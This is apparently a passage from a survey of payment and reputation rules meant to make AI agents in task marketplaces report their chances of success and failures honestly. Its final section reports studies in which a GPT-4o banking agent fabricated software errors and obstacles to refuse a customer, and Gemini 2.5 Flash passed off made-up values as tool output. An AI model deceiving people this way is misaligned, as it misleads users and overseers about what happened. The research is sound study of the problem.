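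EscRepVote avoids this choice over 15 rounds, but it could become too harsh in a market that lasts for years. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the score of any agent with a steady rate of false reports eventually falls to zero, however low that rate. An honest agent that is wrong in one report out of ten would have a score of about 0.36 after 100 reports, and its report alone would no longer trigger a check.

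## Task auctions that ask each agent for its chance of failure

Under CONFESS, a provider is asked about a failure after it happens. A router can also gather information beforehand, by holding an auction in which each provider states its costs and its chance of success. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) studied such auctions in *Fault tolerant mechanism design*. In their model, each provider privately knows what attempting a job would cost it and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The stated chance of success is a self-rating, and they looked for a payment rule under which no provider gains by overstating it.

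### Why a fixed price invites overclaiming

Suppose a correct contract review is worth 100 to the client and a wrong one is worth nothing. Provider A would spend 20 on the job and succeed with probability 0.9. Provider B would spend 10 and succeed with probability 0.6. The expected surplus is the expected value of the work minus its cost. This is 100 × 0.9 − 20 = 70 for A and 100 × 0.6 − 10 = 50 for B, so the client should hire A.

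Suppose the router picks the provider with the highest declared surplus and pays it 50 whether or not it succeeds. B can claim to be certain of success, which raises its declared surplus to 90, and keep 40 after costs. If A also claims certainty, its declared surplus only reaches 80, so the client still gets B, the weaker reviewer.

Paying the 50 only for a correct review wouldn't stop this. B would still expect to gain 20 (0.6 × 50 − 10) by claiming whatever wins the job, while an honest bid would earn it nothing.

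Second-price auctions often produce honest bids because the winner's price depends on the runner-up's bid, and its own bid only decides whether it wins. The obvious extension to uncertain work, paying the winner the expected value of its work minus the runner-up's surplus, makes the winner's pay depend on its own claim, because the router has to calculate the expected value from that claim. If B claims certainty and A is honest, B receives 100 − 70 = 30 before anyone knows whether the review is correct, and makes a profit of 20.

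### Paying for the result

Porter and colleagues' rule waits for the outcome. The winner receives:

V × μ − (the highest surplus that any other provider declared)

V is the value of success, and μ is 1 if the winner completes the job and 0 if it fails. If nobody else declares a positive surplus, the second term is zero. Losing bidders receive nothing. A negative payment is a fine that the winner pays to the client.

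| | A wins with an honest bid | B wins by claiming 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's declared surplus | 70 | 85 |
| Runner-up's declared surplus | 50 | 70 |
| Payment after success | 50 | 30 |
| Payment after failure | −50 | −70 |
| Winner's cost | 20 | 10 |
| Winner's expected gain | 20 | −20 |
| Client's gain, success or failure | 50 | 70 |

A's expected gain is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 − 20 = 20, and B's is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 70 − 10 = −20. The lie leaves the client 20 better off, because B must pay the shortfall on its promise.

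On average, a winner gains its true surplus minus the best surplus that a rival declared. Its own claim affects whether it wins, but not how much it gains. A provider therefore wants to win exactly when its true surplus is larger than the best rival's declared surplus, and an honest bid achieves that whatever the others bid. This guarantee is stronger than the one in CONFESS, where the hotel's honesty depends on the guests' honesty. A provider also loses by being too modest. If A put its chance at 0.6, its declared surplus would fall to 40, B would win, and A would miss out on a gain of 20.

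A provider can misstate its chance of success and its cost together without changing the auction's result, because the rule uses only its surplus. For example, A could state a probability of 1 and a cost of 30 and get the same result as if it had told the truth. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own version of the auction in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*. The router still finds the right provider, but a client deciding whether to pay for a second review can't rely on the winner's stated chance of success.

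The winner receives the full value of success, so it also has good reason to make an effort. In the earlier example, a second pass through a contract cost 1 and cut the chance of failure from 20% to 5%. Under this auction, that pass is worth 15 to the provider. Porter and colleagues note that many of their results hold even if providers can fail on purpose to save costs.

### Who bears the losses

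The client in the example keeps 50 whether A succeeds or fails, so A in effect insures the client. Each failure costs A 70, including the 20 it spent on the work. After three jobs, A has a 27% chance of having lost money overall, although it is the better provider and bid honestly. Porter and colleagues assume that providers care only about their average income, but a small firm that can't afford a series of losses might reasonably stay out. A fixed extra payment large enough to protect providers from losses would make the auction unacceptably expensive.

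The router also has to be able to collect its fines. If B could abandon its account after a failure and pay nothing, its false claim of 0.95 would earn it 0.6 × 30 − 10 = 8 on average. The router therefore needs a deposit. A deposit of 20 would reduce B's average profit from this particular lie to zero, and a deposit of 70 would cover the whole fine.

B can safely be honest. If it states 0.6, it loses the auction and neither pays nor earns anything. The auction keeps no score, so a low bid doesn't count against B in later auctions, whereas an admission would under the Beta system. But honesty doesn't get B any work while A is available. If A is busy and nobody else bids, B's honest bid wins. B then receives 100 for a correct review and nothing for a wrong one. Its expected gain is 50, and the client gains nothing, because the client's share depends on competition between agents.

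The client never loses money on a single task, or on several whose values add up, as long as it can observe success. It can lose money when tasks are worth more together than separately. Porter and colleagues give an example with two tasks that are worth 3 as a pair and nothing separately. Each of two agents can do one of them at no cost. If either agent were missing, the client would get nothing, so each receives the full 3 and the client pays 6 for something worth 3. They prove that no mechanism can rule out such losses in general while also getting honest bids, choosing the best allocation, and leaving honest agents no worse off on average.

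Chains of tasks also weaken the guarantee of honesty. In another of their examples, an object has to travel along two links, and the agent on the second link can't start until the agent on the first succeeds. If the delivery fails, the second agent pays a fine of 2, even when the first agent lost the object. If the first agent overstates its chance of success, the second does better by understating its own, so that the router picks a different path. Honesty is therefore each agent's best choice only if the others are honest, which is a limitation for agents that subcontract parts of a job.

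These losses shrink if the client can verify what the work cost, because it can then reimburse that cost and give every bidder a small share of the surplus from the job. With a 1% share, A would receive 20.8 after a success and 19.8 after a failure, so it would lose 0.2 on a failure instead of 70. The incentive to report honestly also shrinks, because B would lose only 0.2 on average by making its false claim. A marketplace that runs agents on its own servers could measure their computing costs, but a provider that runs its agent elsewhere could inflate the bill.

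### When other agents' opinions enter the estimate

A provider may report its chance of success honestly and still be wrong. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) describes a fictional film company whose supplier, PoorRender, reports a high chance of success. PoorRender believes its images are good enough for a feature film, but the company disagrees. Other agents that have dealt with PoorRender could help the company make a better estimate. *Trust-Based Mechanism Design* (Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2004) had earlier presented an auction based on pooled opinions of this kind.

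Asking agents about their rivals gives them a new way to cheat. Ramchurn and colleagues show this with two agents that have no costs and compete for a task worth 1. Each agent states a chance of success for itself and for the other, and the router averages the two numbers given for each agent.

| | Chance for agent 1 | Chance for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's opinion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Agent 2's opinion | 0.8 | 0.6 |
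| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should win. But if agent 1 puts agent 2's chance at zero, agent 2's average falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. Under a simple extension of Porter and colleagues' rule, the router would ignore everything agent 1 said when setting agent 1's payment. The best alternative would then be agent 2, at its own reported 0.6, so agent 1 expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, whereas it would have gained nothing with honest opinions.

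The remedy is to pay the losing agents as well. After costs, every agent ends up with the surplus that the job actually produces, minus a constant that doesn't depend on its own statements. Suppose the constant is 0.6. If agent 2 does the job, agent 1's expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 without doing any work. If agent 1 disparaged agent 2 to win the job, its expected payoff would fall to 0.1. Each agent now earns the most when the best provider wins, even if that is a rival. An honest weak provider does better than in the original auction because it can earn money by pointing the client to a stronger one.

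The client pays for this. If some agents may have only a 0.3 chance of success and the client wants all of them to take part, the constant can't be above 0.3. When a provider with a 0.8 chance of success does the job, the two agents together receive 1.0 on average for work worth 0.8. The client could instead keep the constant at 0.6 and let the weakest agents leave. Ramchurn and colleagues also describe a constant that varies with the other agents' statements and reduces the client's payments. In all of these versions, a losing bidder may have to pay a fine if the winner fails, and an owner could try to collect several payments by registering several agents.

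Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) proved in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* that payment after verified results keeps agents truthful about each other if and only if the router pools their opinions in a multilinear way. Pooling is multilinear if changing one agent's opinion, while the rest stay fixed, changes the estimate in proportion. A weighted average meets this condition, but taking the most pessimistic opinion or discarding outliers does not, even though discarding outliers is a natural defence against false reports.

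There is little experimental evidence on whether agents would be honest under these rules. Dash and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of their 2004 auction. In the long run, it always chose the most successful and cheapest agents, and it chose better than comparable models when some reports were biased. But Ramchurn and colleagues, including all three of its designers, later concluded that this version gave agents strong incentives to overstate their chances of success, because payments didn't depend on whether they succeeded.

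The tests of the corrected version measured only how long a computer takes to find the best allocation. With 20 clients and 15 providers, the slowest runs took 34 seconds for five tasks, 40 minutes for eight and three days for ten. Choosing a provider for a single task is quick, so the delay is mainly a problem for markets that allocate many related tasks at once.

### Judging success when the evaluator makes mistakes

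Chen and colleagues adapt Porter and colleagues' payment rule to route questions among language models. The models' owners bid, the winning model answers, and an automated evaluator accepts or rejects the answer. The winner receives V if the evaluator accepts, minus the runner-up's surplus. Since the evaluator can be wrong, an owner's best bid uses the chance that the evaluator will accept the answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is correct.

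The difference could be large in contract review. Suppose the evaluator accepts every correct review but catches only 40% of wrong ones. A's chance of acceptance is 0.96 and B's is 0.84. Their surpluses become 76 and 74, so A barely wins. If the evaluator catches less than a third of wrong reviews, B wins, even though both providers bid as the auction intends. If it catches only 5%, it would accept B's work 98% of the time. If B were the only bidder, the client would then pay 98 on average for work worth 60.

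Chen and colleagues show that the client doesn't lose money on average if competition is strong enough to cover the evaluator's errors, or if the evaluator is strict enough to accept winners' work no more often than the work is correct. They also prove an upper limit on the surplus lost through errors, but it is loose. In their simulated market, a job is worth 20 and the best provider's surplus is 5.25. If providers and the evaluator both make errors large enough to move an estimate of 0.88 to somewhere between 0.82 and 0.92, the limit is 10, almost twice that surplus.

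The client also has a reason to lie about the result. If it rejected a correct review from A, it would save the payment of 50, collect a fine of 50, and still have the review. Chen and colleagues require the client to commit to an evaluator before bidding starts. Ramchurn and colleagues argue that clients will report successes honestly because they want good providers to stay in business, but a client that expects to buy only once doesn't have that incentive.

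Using recorded answers from 11 older models, Chen and colleagues' auction balanced quality and cost better than five existing routers on all six benchmarks. The improvement over the best of these routers ranged from 0.0003 to 0.03 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The bids came from small neural networks trained to predict each model's accuracy. No model stated its own chance of success and no owner tried to cheat, so the results are evidence about routing quality, not honesty.

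### Language models that misjudge their own chances

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, did ask models for their own estimates. Six models read 93 programming tasks and stated how likely they were to complete each one in a single attempt. Three of them had the same actual success rate but very different opinions of themselves:

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Simulated auctions won |
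|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |

Fradkin and Krishnan turned each estimate into a break-even price for the model, given its computing costs and a $2 penalty for failure. Each model then bid alone against a random price limit between $0 and $1. Ignoring computing costs, a provider that succeeds 80.6% of the time breaks even at about $0.48. GPT-5.2's average estimate implies a price of $1.16, more than the client would ever pay, while Gemini's implies $0.15, too little to cover its failures.

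A formula set the models' prices, so they weren't bidding strategically. GPT-5.2 lost work because it underestimated itself, so overclaiming was only part of the problem, as it was in Ma and colleagues' contract experiment. Payment by results gives a provider a reason to state what it believes, but it can't make the belief accurate. A provider that overestimates itself will win jobs that lose it money, and one that underestimates itself will miss profitable jobs.

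When Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a summary of its record on other tasks, the average gap between stated and actual success rates fell from 0.107 to 0.062. Average profit hardly changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, probably because the models had learned roughly how often they fail but still couldn't tell which tasks they would fail on.

A router can also correct the bids. In *Agora* (2026), language-model agents bid their chance of success, and most of those examined were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.222 for grok-4-1-fast-reasoning and 0.357 for qwen3-14b. A separate program adjusts the bids before the auction. For Qwen3-VL, it narrowed the gap from 0.182 to 0.100. Such a program needs past results, so it can do little for a new agent.

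Even a model that has the right number may not bid it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes an auction in which the best strategy was to bid one's true value, 90. Llama-4-scout-17b bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama-3.1-8b-instant made a truthful winning bid in only one of 30, with bids between 75 and 100. The right bidder still won every time, but errors of that size could change the winner in a closer contest.

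*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more general objection. It proves that for auctions in the second-price family, under any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts gives at least one language-model agent a reason to misreport. The proof assumes that an agent's preferences depend on its prompt, so the agent has no single true value that payments could reward it for reporting. This is less of a problem if the agent's owner sets the bids, because the owner pays the fines and the owner's interest in money doesn't change with the prompt. The owner could use a separate program to calculate bids from past results, much as Chen and colleagues did, and use the language model only for the task.

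## Payment rules for answering "I don't know"

In the auctions in the previous section, each provider must report its exact chance of success. Often a client only needs a provider that answers when it is reasonably sure and refuses when it isn't. A payment rule can produce this behavior by making a refusal worth more than a poor guess but less than a good answer.

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed such a rule for crowdsourcing, where companies pay people online to label photographs or transcribe recordings. Workers usually earn more by completing more questions, so they also answer ones they are unsure about. Shah and Zhou give them an "I'm not sure" button and a financial reason to use it honestly.

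### Double or nothing

The client first chooses a threshold T, the lowest confidence at which it wants an answer. It then mixes a few test questions, whose answers it already knows, with the real ones, so that the worker can't tell which are which. The worker's pay starts at a small sum, and each test question changes it:

- A correct answer multiplies the pay by 1/T.
- A skipped question multiplies it by 1.
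- A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.

With T = 0.5, three test questions and a starting sum of 10 cents, each correct answer doubles the pay, up to 80 cents, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

If a worker thinks an answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer multiplies the expected pay by:

p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

Skipping multiplies it by 1, so the worker should answer only if p is greater than T. At T = 0.5, an answer with a confidence of 0.7 multiplies expected pay by 1.4, and one with a confidence of 0.4 multiplies it by 0.8. Here is what a worker can expect with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three test questions:

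| Questions answered | Expected pay |
|---|---|
| None | 10 cents |
| The first | 18 cents |
| The first two | 21.6 cents |
| All three | 13 cents |

The worker doesn't know which questions count, but the same reasoning holds for any three, so it pays to follow it throughout.

The threshold has to suit the type of question. Anyone can get a yes-or-no question right half the time by guessing, so T = 0.5 would give nobody a reason to skip one. When Shah and Zhou asked workers whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge, they set T at two thirds.

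They also extended the rule to several levels of confidence. In a task about dog breeds, an answer marked at the higher of two confidence levels doubled the pay if it was right and reduced it to zero if it was wrong, as before. An answer at the lower level multiplied the pay by about 1.66 if it was right and 0.67 if it was wrong. Under these rules, a worker earns the most on average by skipping when their confidence is below one third, choosing the lower level between one third and two thirds, and choosing the higher level above that.

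### Why one mistake costs everything

Gentler rules also make honesty the best choice, but they can pay more for guessing than double or nothing, where one mistake loses all the pay. For example, the client could add up the pay, giving 26.7 cents for each correct test answer, half of that for a skip and nothing for an error. A worker who clicked at random on yes-or-no questions would then earn 40 cents on average, half the maximum, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing.

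Shah and Zhou impose a "no free lunch" condition: a worker who attempts some test questions and answers all of those incorrectly must receive the minimum payment. They prove that the only incentive-compatible rule that meets this condition is double or nothing, with the multiplier 2 replaced by 1/T for other thresholds.

The condition covers only workers who get everything wrong, so it is surprising that it leads to a rule that cancels the pay for any error at all. The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly T. For this worker, answering and skipping must be equally good:

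T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Suppose the worker gets one test question wrong and skips the others. The condition sets the pay at zero. If the worker then answers one of the skipped questions, the left side of the equation must still equal zero. Pay can't be negative, so the worker gets nothing even if the second answer is right. Repeating this step for the remaining questions shows that one mistake always reduces the pay to zero. The same equation then makes a correct answer worth 1/T times as much as a skip.

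A worker who skips everything still keeps the 10 cents. Shah and Zhou prove that no incentive-compatible rule can eliminate this payment. If skipping everything earned only the minimum, a worker who was unsure of every question would do better to guess at least one answer.

In a market of software agents, an owner could exploit this by registering thousands of agents that refuse every question and collecting 10 cents for each. The client can shrink each payment by adding test questions. With ten of them at T = 0.5, it falls below a thousandth of the maximum. But more test questions make pay less predictable for good providers. A provider that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers and losing the whole payment.

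The rule has a practical advantage over the auctions that fine a provider for failing. A provider can lose its pay but never owes anything, so the client doesn't need to hold a deposit. To use the rule for contract review, the client would need test contracts that contain known flaws and that providers couldn't tell apart from real contracts.

### What paid workers did

Shah and Zhou tried the rule in 2013 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They set nine tasks, such as transcribing number plates and matching flags to continents. For each task, 35 workers received conventional pay for each correct test answer, 35 could skip questions under the double-or-nothing rule, and 35 could also state their confidence. Workers completed 945 tasks in total.

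Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and the total pay was usually the same or lower. Zhou's slides, also titled *Double or Nothing*, give figures for three tasks:

| Task | Questions | Share skipped | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge | 21 | 20% | 75% |
| Identifying dog breeds | 85 | 25% | 60% |
| Transcribing text | 12 | 25% | 50% |

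Some of this reduction is automatic, because workers skip the questions they would most often get wrong. Skipping also leaves the client with fewer answers to combine, so a fairer test is whether the combined answers of several workers give better labels. Shah and Zhou ran this test on the five multiple-choice tasks, using majority votes among 3 to 11 workers. The skip option still reduced errors in most cases, often by half or more.

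The payment rule's contribution is harder to determine. Workers on conventional pay had no skip button, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the button from that of the payment rule. Shah and Zhou also doubt that people fully understood the rule in such short tasks, and they expect that moderately different amounts would have produced similar results. The experiments are good evidence that people use a skip option sensibly, but the argument that they would still do so after years of looking for loopholes depends on the proof.

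### Why experts who want to look competent guess

A provider may care more about its reputation than about the fee for one job. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2020) model an expert who wants to seem competent. They find that checking the expert's answers afterwards isn't enough to make the expert admit ignorance.

In the model, a client asks an expert a yes-or-no question, such as whether a court would enforce clause 14. Some questions can't be answered yet, perhaps because no court has ruled on the point. A competent expert knows the answer whenever it is knowable and recognises when it isn't. An incompetent expert doesn't know the answer or whether it is knowable. After hearing the advice, the client estimates the probability that the expert is competent, and the expert wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

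Suppose half of all experts are competent, 40% of questions are answerable, and the right answer is "yes" 60% of the time. If every expert were honest, the client would hear "I don't know" from incompetent experts (50% of cases) and from competent experts with unanswerable questions (30%). An expert who said it would therefore have a 37.5% chance (30/80) of being competent.

Now suppose the client eventually learns the right answer. An expert who doesn't know it can guess "yes", which is right 60% of the time. If the guess is right, the client will feel sure that the expert is competent, because it expects only informed experts to answer. If the guess is wrong, the client learns that the expert didn't know, just as it would have from "I don't know", and again estimates a 37.5% chance that the expert is competent. Guessing gives an average estimate of 75%, twice what honesty gives, so experts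 without an answer will guess.

This argument assumes that a wrong guess can't look worse than an admission of ignorance. If the client believed that only incompetent experts guess, a wrong guess would reduce its estimate to zero, and in some cases that would keep experts honest. Backus and Little reject this belief because competent experts without an answer have the same reason to guess as incompetent ones. In the example, the belief wouldn't stop experts from guessing anyway, since guessing would still give an average of 60%.

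A client who pays for answers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance that a wrong answer earns less than a refusal. A router could use a scoring formula that ranks a wrong answer below a refusal, as the Beta system does when it ignores refusals. But this helps only if clients hire by the formula. If they conclude that a provider that often refuses is probably incompetent, the provider again has a reason to guess, as in Backus and Little's model.

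### Checking the question as well as the answer

Backus and Little's solution is for the client to find out whether the question was answerable. Suppose it learns this as well as the right answer. With the same numbers as before, the client's average estimate that an expert is competent would be:

| Expert | Says "I don't know" | Guesses "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, with an unanswerable question | 50% | 0% |
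| Incompetent | 30% | 24% |

If the question was unanswerable, even the best expert should have said "I don't know", so the client learns nothing from that response and keeps its original estimate of 50%. A competent expert knows that saying "I don't know" won't lower this estimate and that any answer would expose it as a bluffer.

The incompetent expert can't tell whether a question is answerable. Saying "I don't know" works if the question turns out to be unanswerable, which gives 0.6 × 50% = 30%. A guess works only if the question was answerable and the answer was "yes", which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. So in this example, even incompetent experts do best by being honest. If more than about 45% of questions were answerable, incompetent experts would sometimes guess, but competent experts would still admit when they had no answer.

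If experts care even slightly about whether the client makes a good decision, the client may only need to check whether the question was answerable, not learn the right answer. In the example, competent experts would then be honest, and incompetent ones would say "I don't know" 80% of the time. This could be very useful in contract review, where the client may never learn the right answer.

Backus and Little suggest having other experts judge whether a question can be answered, without trying to answer it. They see this as a reason for experts to be managed by other experts. Without reviewing the rest of a contract, a second lawyer could confirm that no court had ruled on one of its clauses. Some checks take even less work, such as looking for an annex that provider B says is missing.

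The model assumes that competent experts always recognise an unanswerable question. Language models may not, since those that Fradkin and Krishnan tested apparently couldn't tell which tasks they would fail. A router that checked answerability would sometimes wrongly classify a capable language model as incompetent because it had answered a question it should have refused.

### Exams that reward guessing

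Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and train new models to do well on them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models keep stating plausible falsehoods. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will rank above one that has the same knowledge but doesn't guess.

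Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench for programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but under its grading instructions a refusal might score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is:

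p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

On a single question, this rule is the same as Shah and Zhou's with a different starting point. At a threshold of 50%, the scores are 1, 0 and −1 for a correct answer, a refusal and a wrong answer. Adding 1 to each gives 2, 1 and 0, the multipliers in double or nothing. The rules differ over several questions because an exam adds up the points, so one mistake doesn't cancel all the other points.

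Some older exams and earlier tests of language models for false statements also penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because a model must be told the penalty to determine when to decline to answer. They also want the established benchmarks to adopt the rule, since developers can ignore a low score on a specialised honesty test if the main rankings still reward guessing.

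Their rule treats every error as equally serious, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In a contract review, missing the liability cap would do far more harm than getting a date slightly wrong. A client that knew which clauses mattered most could set a higher threshold for them.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

One benchmark with such a penalty is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 factual questions on subjects including law, health and business. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals count as zero. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the models tested scored above zero.

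Scores have risen quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a spring 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that created the benchmark, with a score of 33. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The real improvement was probably larger, because the firm removed the easiest questions between the two dates, which lowered most models' scores.

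Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its score of 67 therefore means that it answered about 12% wrongly and refused or only partially answered the remaining 9%. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 9 points instead of 1, the same answers would score about −29, which is worse than refusing every question. A model that knew about the higher penalty might refuse more often, but the comparison still shows why a router can't use one benchmark score to choose providers for both casual and high-stakes questions.

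Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. The lowest rate was 4%, for two Gemini 4 models. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, came next with 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a client should look at accuracy too.

Benchmarks like this are still unusual. Artificial Analysis lists about forty benchmarks, and AA-Omniscience is the only one whose short description explains how it treats a refusal. Another, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, tests legal work and gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages a model from adding doubtful claims that nobody asked for. But if the model also loses its credit for leaving out a required point, it still does better by guessing that point than by admitting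 it doesn't know.

Developers can also reward refusals during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models earned a partial reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Clients want different confidence thresholds, so a model trained to refuse below a single threshold won't suit all of them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead has the model give an answer along with its confidence, so that each client can apply its own threshold. In one version, the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance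 of being right expects 0.49 points if it states 70%, but only 0.40 if it claims to be certain. A provider trained this way could state the same confidence to every client, and a client with a risky contract could turn down an answer that another would accept.

### When the judge dislikes doubt

These rules all depend on somebody marking the answers correctly. Marketplaces that want quick ratings may use a language model to mark answers, as do four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. The researchers warn that the model may sometimes accept a wrong answer.

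A judge that accepts some wrong answers can lead a provider to answer at lower confidence than intended, even if the judge never rejects a correct answer. Suppose it accepts 40% of wrong answers, and the provider faces double or nothing with T = 0.5. The provider should answer whenever the chance of acceptance is above 50%, which happens once its confidence exceeds about 17%, because 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.83 is roughly 0.5. A client that knows the judge's error rate can restore the intended threshold of 50% by setting T at 0.7, so that an accepted answer multiplies the pay by 1.43.

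A judge that marks down cautious wording causes a different problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested language models as judges, with some tests marking single answers and others comparing pairs. All the models, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers containing phrases that express how sure the writer is, and the bias was stronger when the phrases expressed doubt.

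Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer that is worded plainly but rejects a third of the correct answers that begin with "I'm fairly sure, but". A provider that is 90% confident would multiply its expected pay by 1.8 with the plain version and by only 1.2 with the cautious one. It would soon learn to leave out the warning, even though it is true and the client would want to see it.

The models in that study are now two years old, and newer judges may be fairer. A marketplace can test this by giving its own judge the same answers with and without the cautious phrases. It could also ask providers to state their confidence in a separate field that the client can see but the judge can't, so that the judge grades only the answer.

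A similar bias can enter a model's training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the programs that score a model's answers during training often favour confidence and fluency over accuracy, so the model learns to make up detailed answers. A provider could therefore sound confident before it has competed for any job.

Human clients can penalise doubt too. Backus and Little quote a story in which job interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey told Daryl Morey, later a well-known basketball executive, that he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. Morey replied that this was because he wasn't certain. The interviewers explained that clients were paying $500,000 a year, so a consultant had to be sure.

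## Reputation that credits truthful explanations of failure

A provider that fails at a job may have a true explanation, such as a flood that closed the road or a legal database that was down. The Beta system and FIRE ignore such explanations. Some researchers have tried to include them in the reputation score, but this is difficult because providers can make them up.

### Failures that predict little

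Miles and Griffiths (2015), in *Accounting for Circumstances in Reputation Assessment*, point out that an honest rating can mislead. If a flood delays a reliable delivery service, the client's bad rating is accurate but a poor guide to next week's deliveries. New providers suffer most, because a few such ratings can stop clients from hiring them again. The usual remedy is to let all ratings fade with age. Miles and Griffiths call this "a blunt instrument", because a rating from yesterday's flood counts almost in full while older ratings from ordinary days count for little.

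They propose searching detailed records of past jobs for circumstances that no longer apply. Miles and Griffiths describe three of these in a longer paper, *Incorporating Mitigating Circumstances into Reputation Assessment*:

- *A poor subcontractor.* The provider relied on another firm that did its part badly or slowly, and has since stopped using it.
- *A freak event.* A flood or a cloud of volcanic ash disrupted the job.
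- *A poor employer.* The provider worked for an organisation with bad practices and has since left.

The first and third can also count against a provider. A good result should also count for less if it depended on a subcontractor the provider no longer uses.

When the search finds one of these circumstances, the rating gets less weight. In the simulation, a rating from a freak event counted for a quarter of its normal weight. Suppose a delivery company, rated on a scale from 0 to 1, has nine ratings of 0.9 and one of 0.1 from the day of a flood. Its plain average is 0.82. With the flood rating at a quarter of its weight, the average is (8.1 + 0.025)/9.25, or about 0.88.

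Miles and Griffiths simulated 100 agents that provided services to each other over 1,000 rounds. With all three circumstances present (freak events, employers and subcontractors), their method gave clients 10.1% more value than FIRE did. Excusing freak events accounted for little of this. The gain was 1.1% with freak events alone, compared with up to 13.2% with employers alone. FIRE probably handles one-off events already, because a rating in this simulation lost half its weight after five rounds. With subcontractors alone, the method beat FIRE by 1.6% if it also gave older ratings less weight, but did clearly worse if it didn't. Miles and Griffiths had not yet found out why.

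### Anyone can claim a flood

The simulated records were all complete and true. Miles and Griffiths acknowledge that a real provider may not want to release records of its failures, and suggest that contracts could require it to keep them, perhaps with a notary involved. But under a rule that only changes the weights, the delivery company could also invent a flood after any isolated failure and raise its score from 0.82 to 0.88. Barakat, Mahmoud and colleagues (2016) warn in *Reputation-based Provider Incentivisation for Provenance Provision* that such a rule may encourage false reports.

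Language models sometimes invent excuses of this kind. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a test of a banking agent running on GPT-4o. When a user warned that the connection would drop unless the agent handed over information, the agent produced three fake software error messages. It went back to normal when the user offered a one-time password.

In later experiments, a second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The banking agent blamed a slow hand-off between two computer systems, although its instructions mentioned neither the hand-off nor a separate billing system. It invented obstacles in six of eight long conversations in which the researchers had blocked most or all of the honest ways to turn the customer down. When the honest ways were open, it invented none in 360 turns. GPT-4o, the only model in the study, is now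 old.

False excuses seem to be rarer in ordinary work. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 requests for facts that it could get only from a tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. When instructed to base its answer on the tool's output, the model answered dishonestly in 14.1% of cases, nearly always by presenting a value as if the tool had worked. Only one response declined to answer and gave a false reason, compared with 12 under neutral instructions.

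The model never misreported a failure under the first set of instructions when the tool returned an explicit error. Requiring it to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. A marketplace that wants agents to report their circumstances truthfully could start with a similar status field. However, the model had no reputation at stake, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would make excuses to protect a score.

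### Asking others who were there

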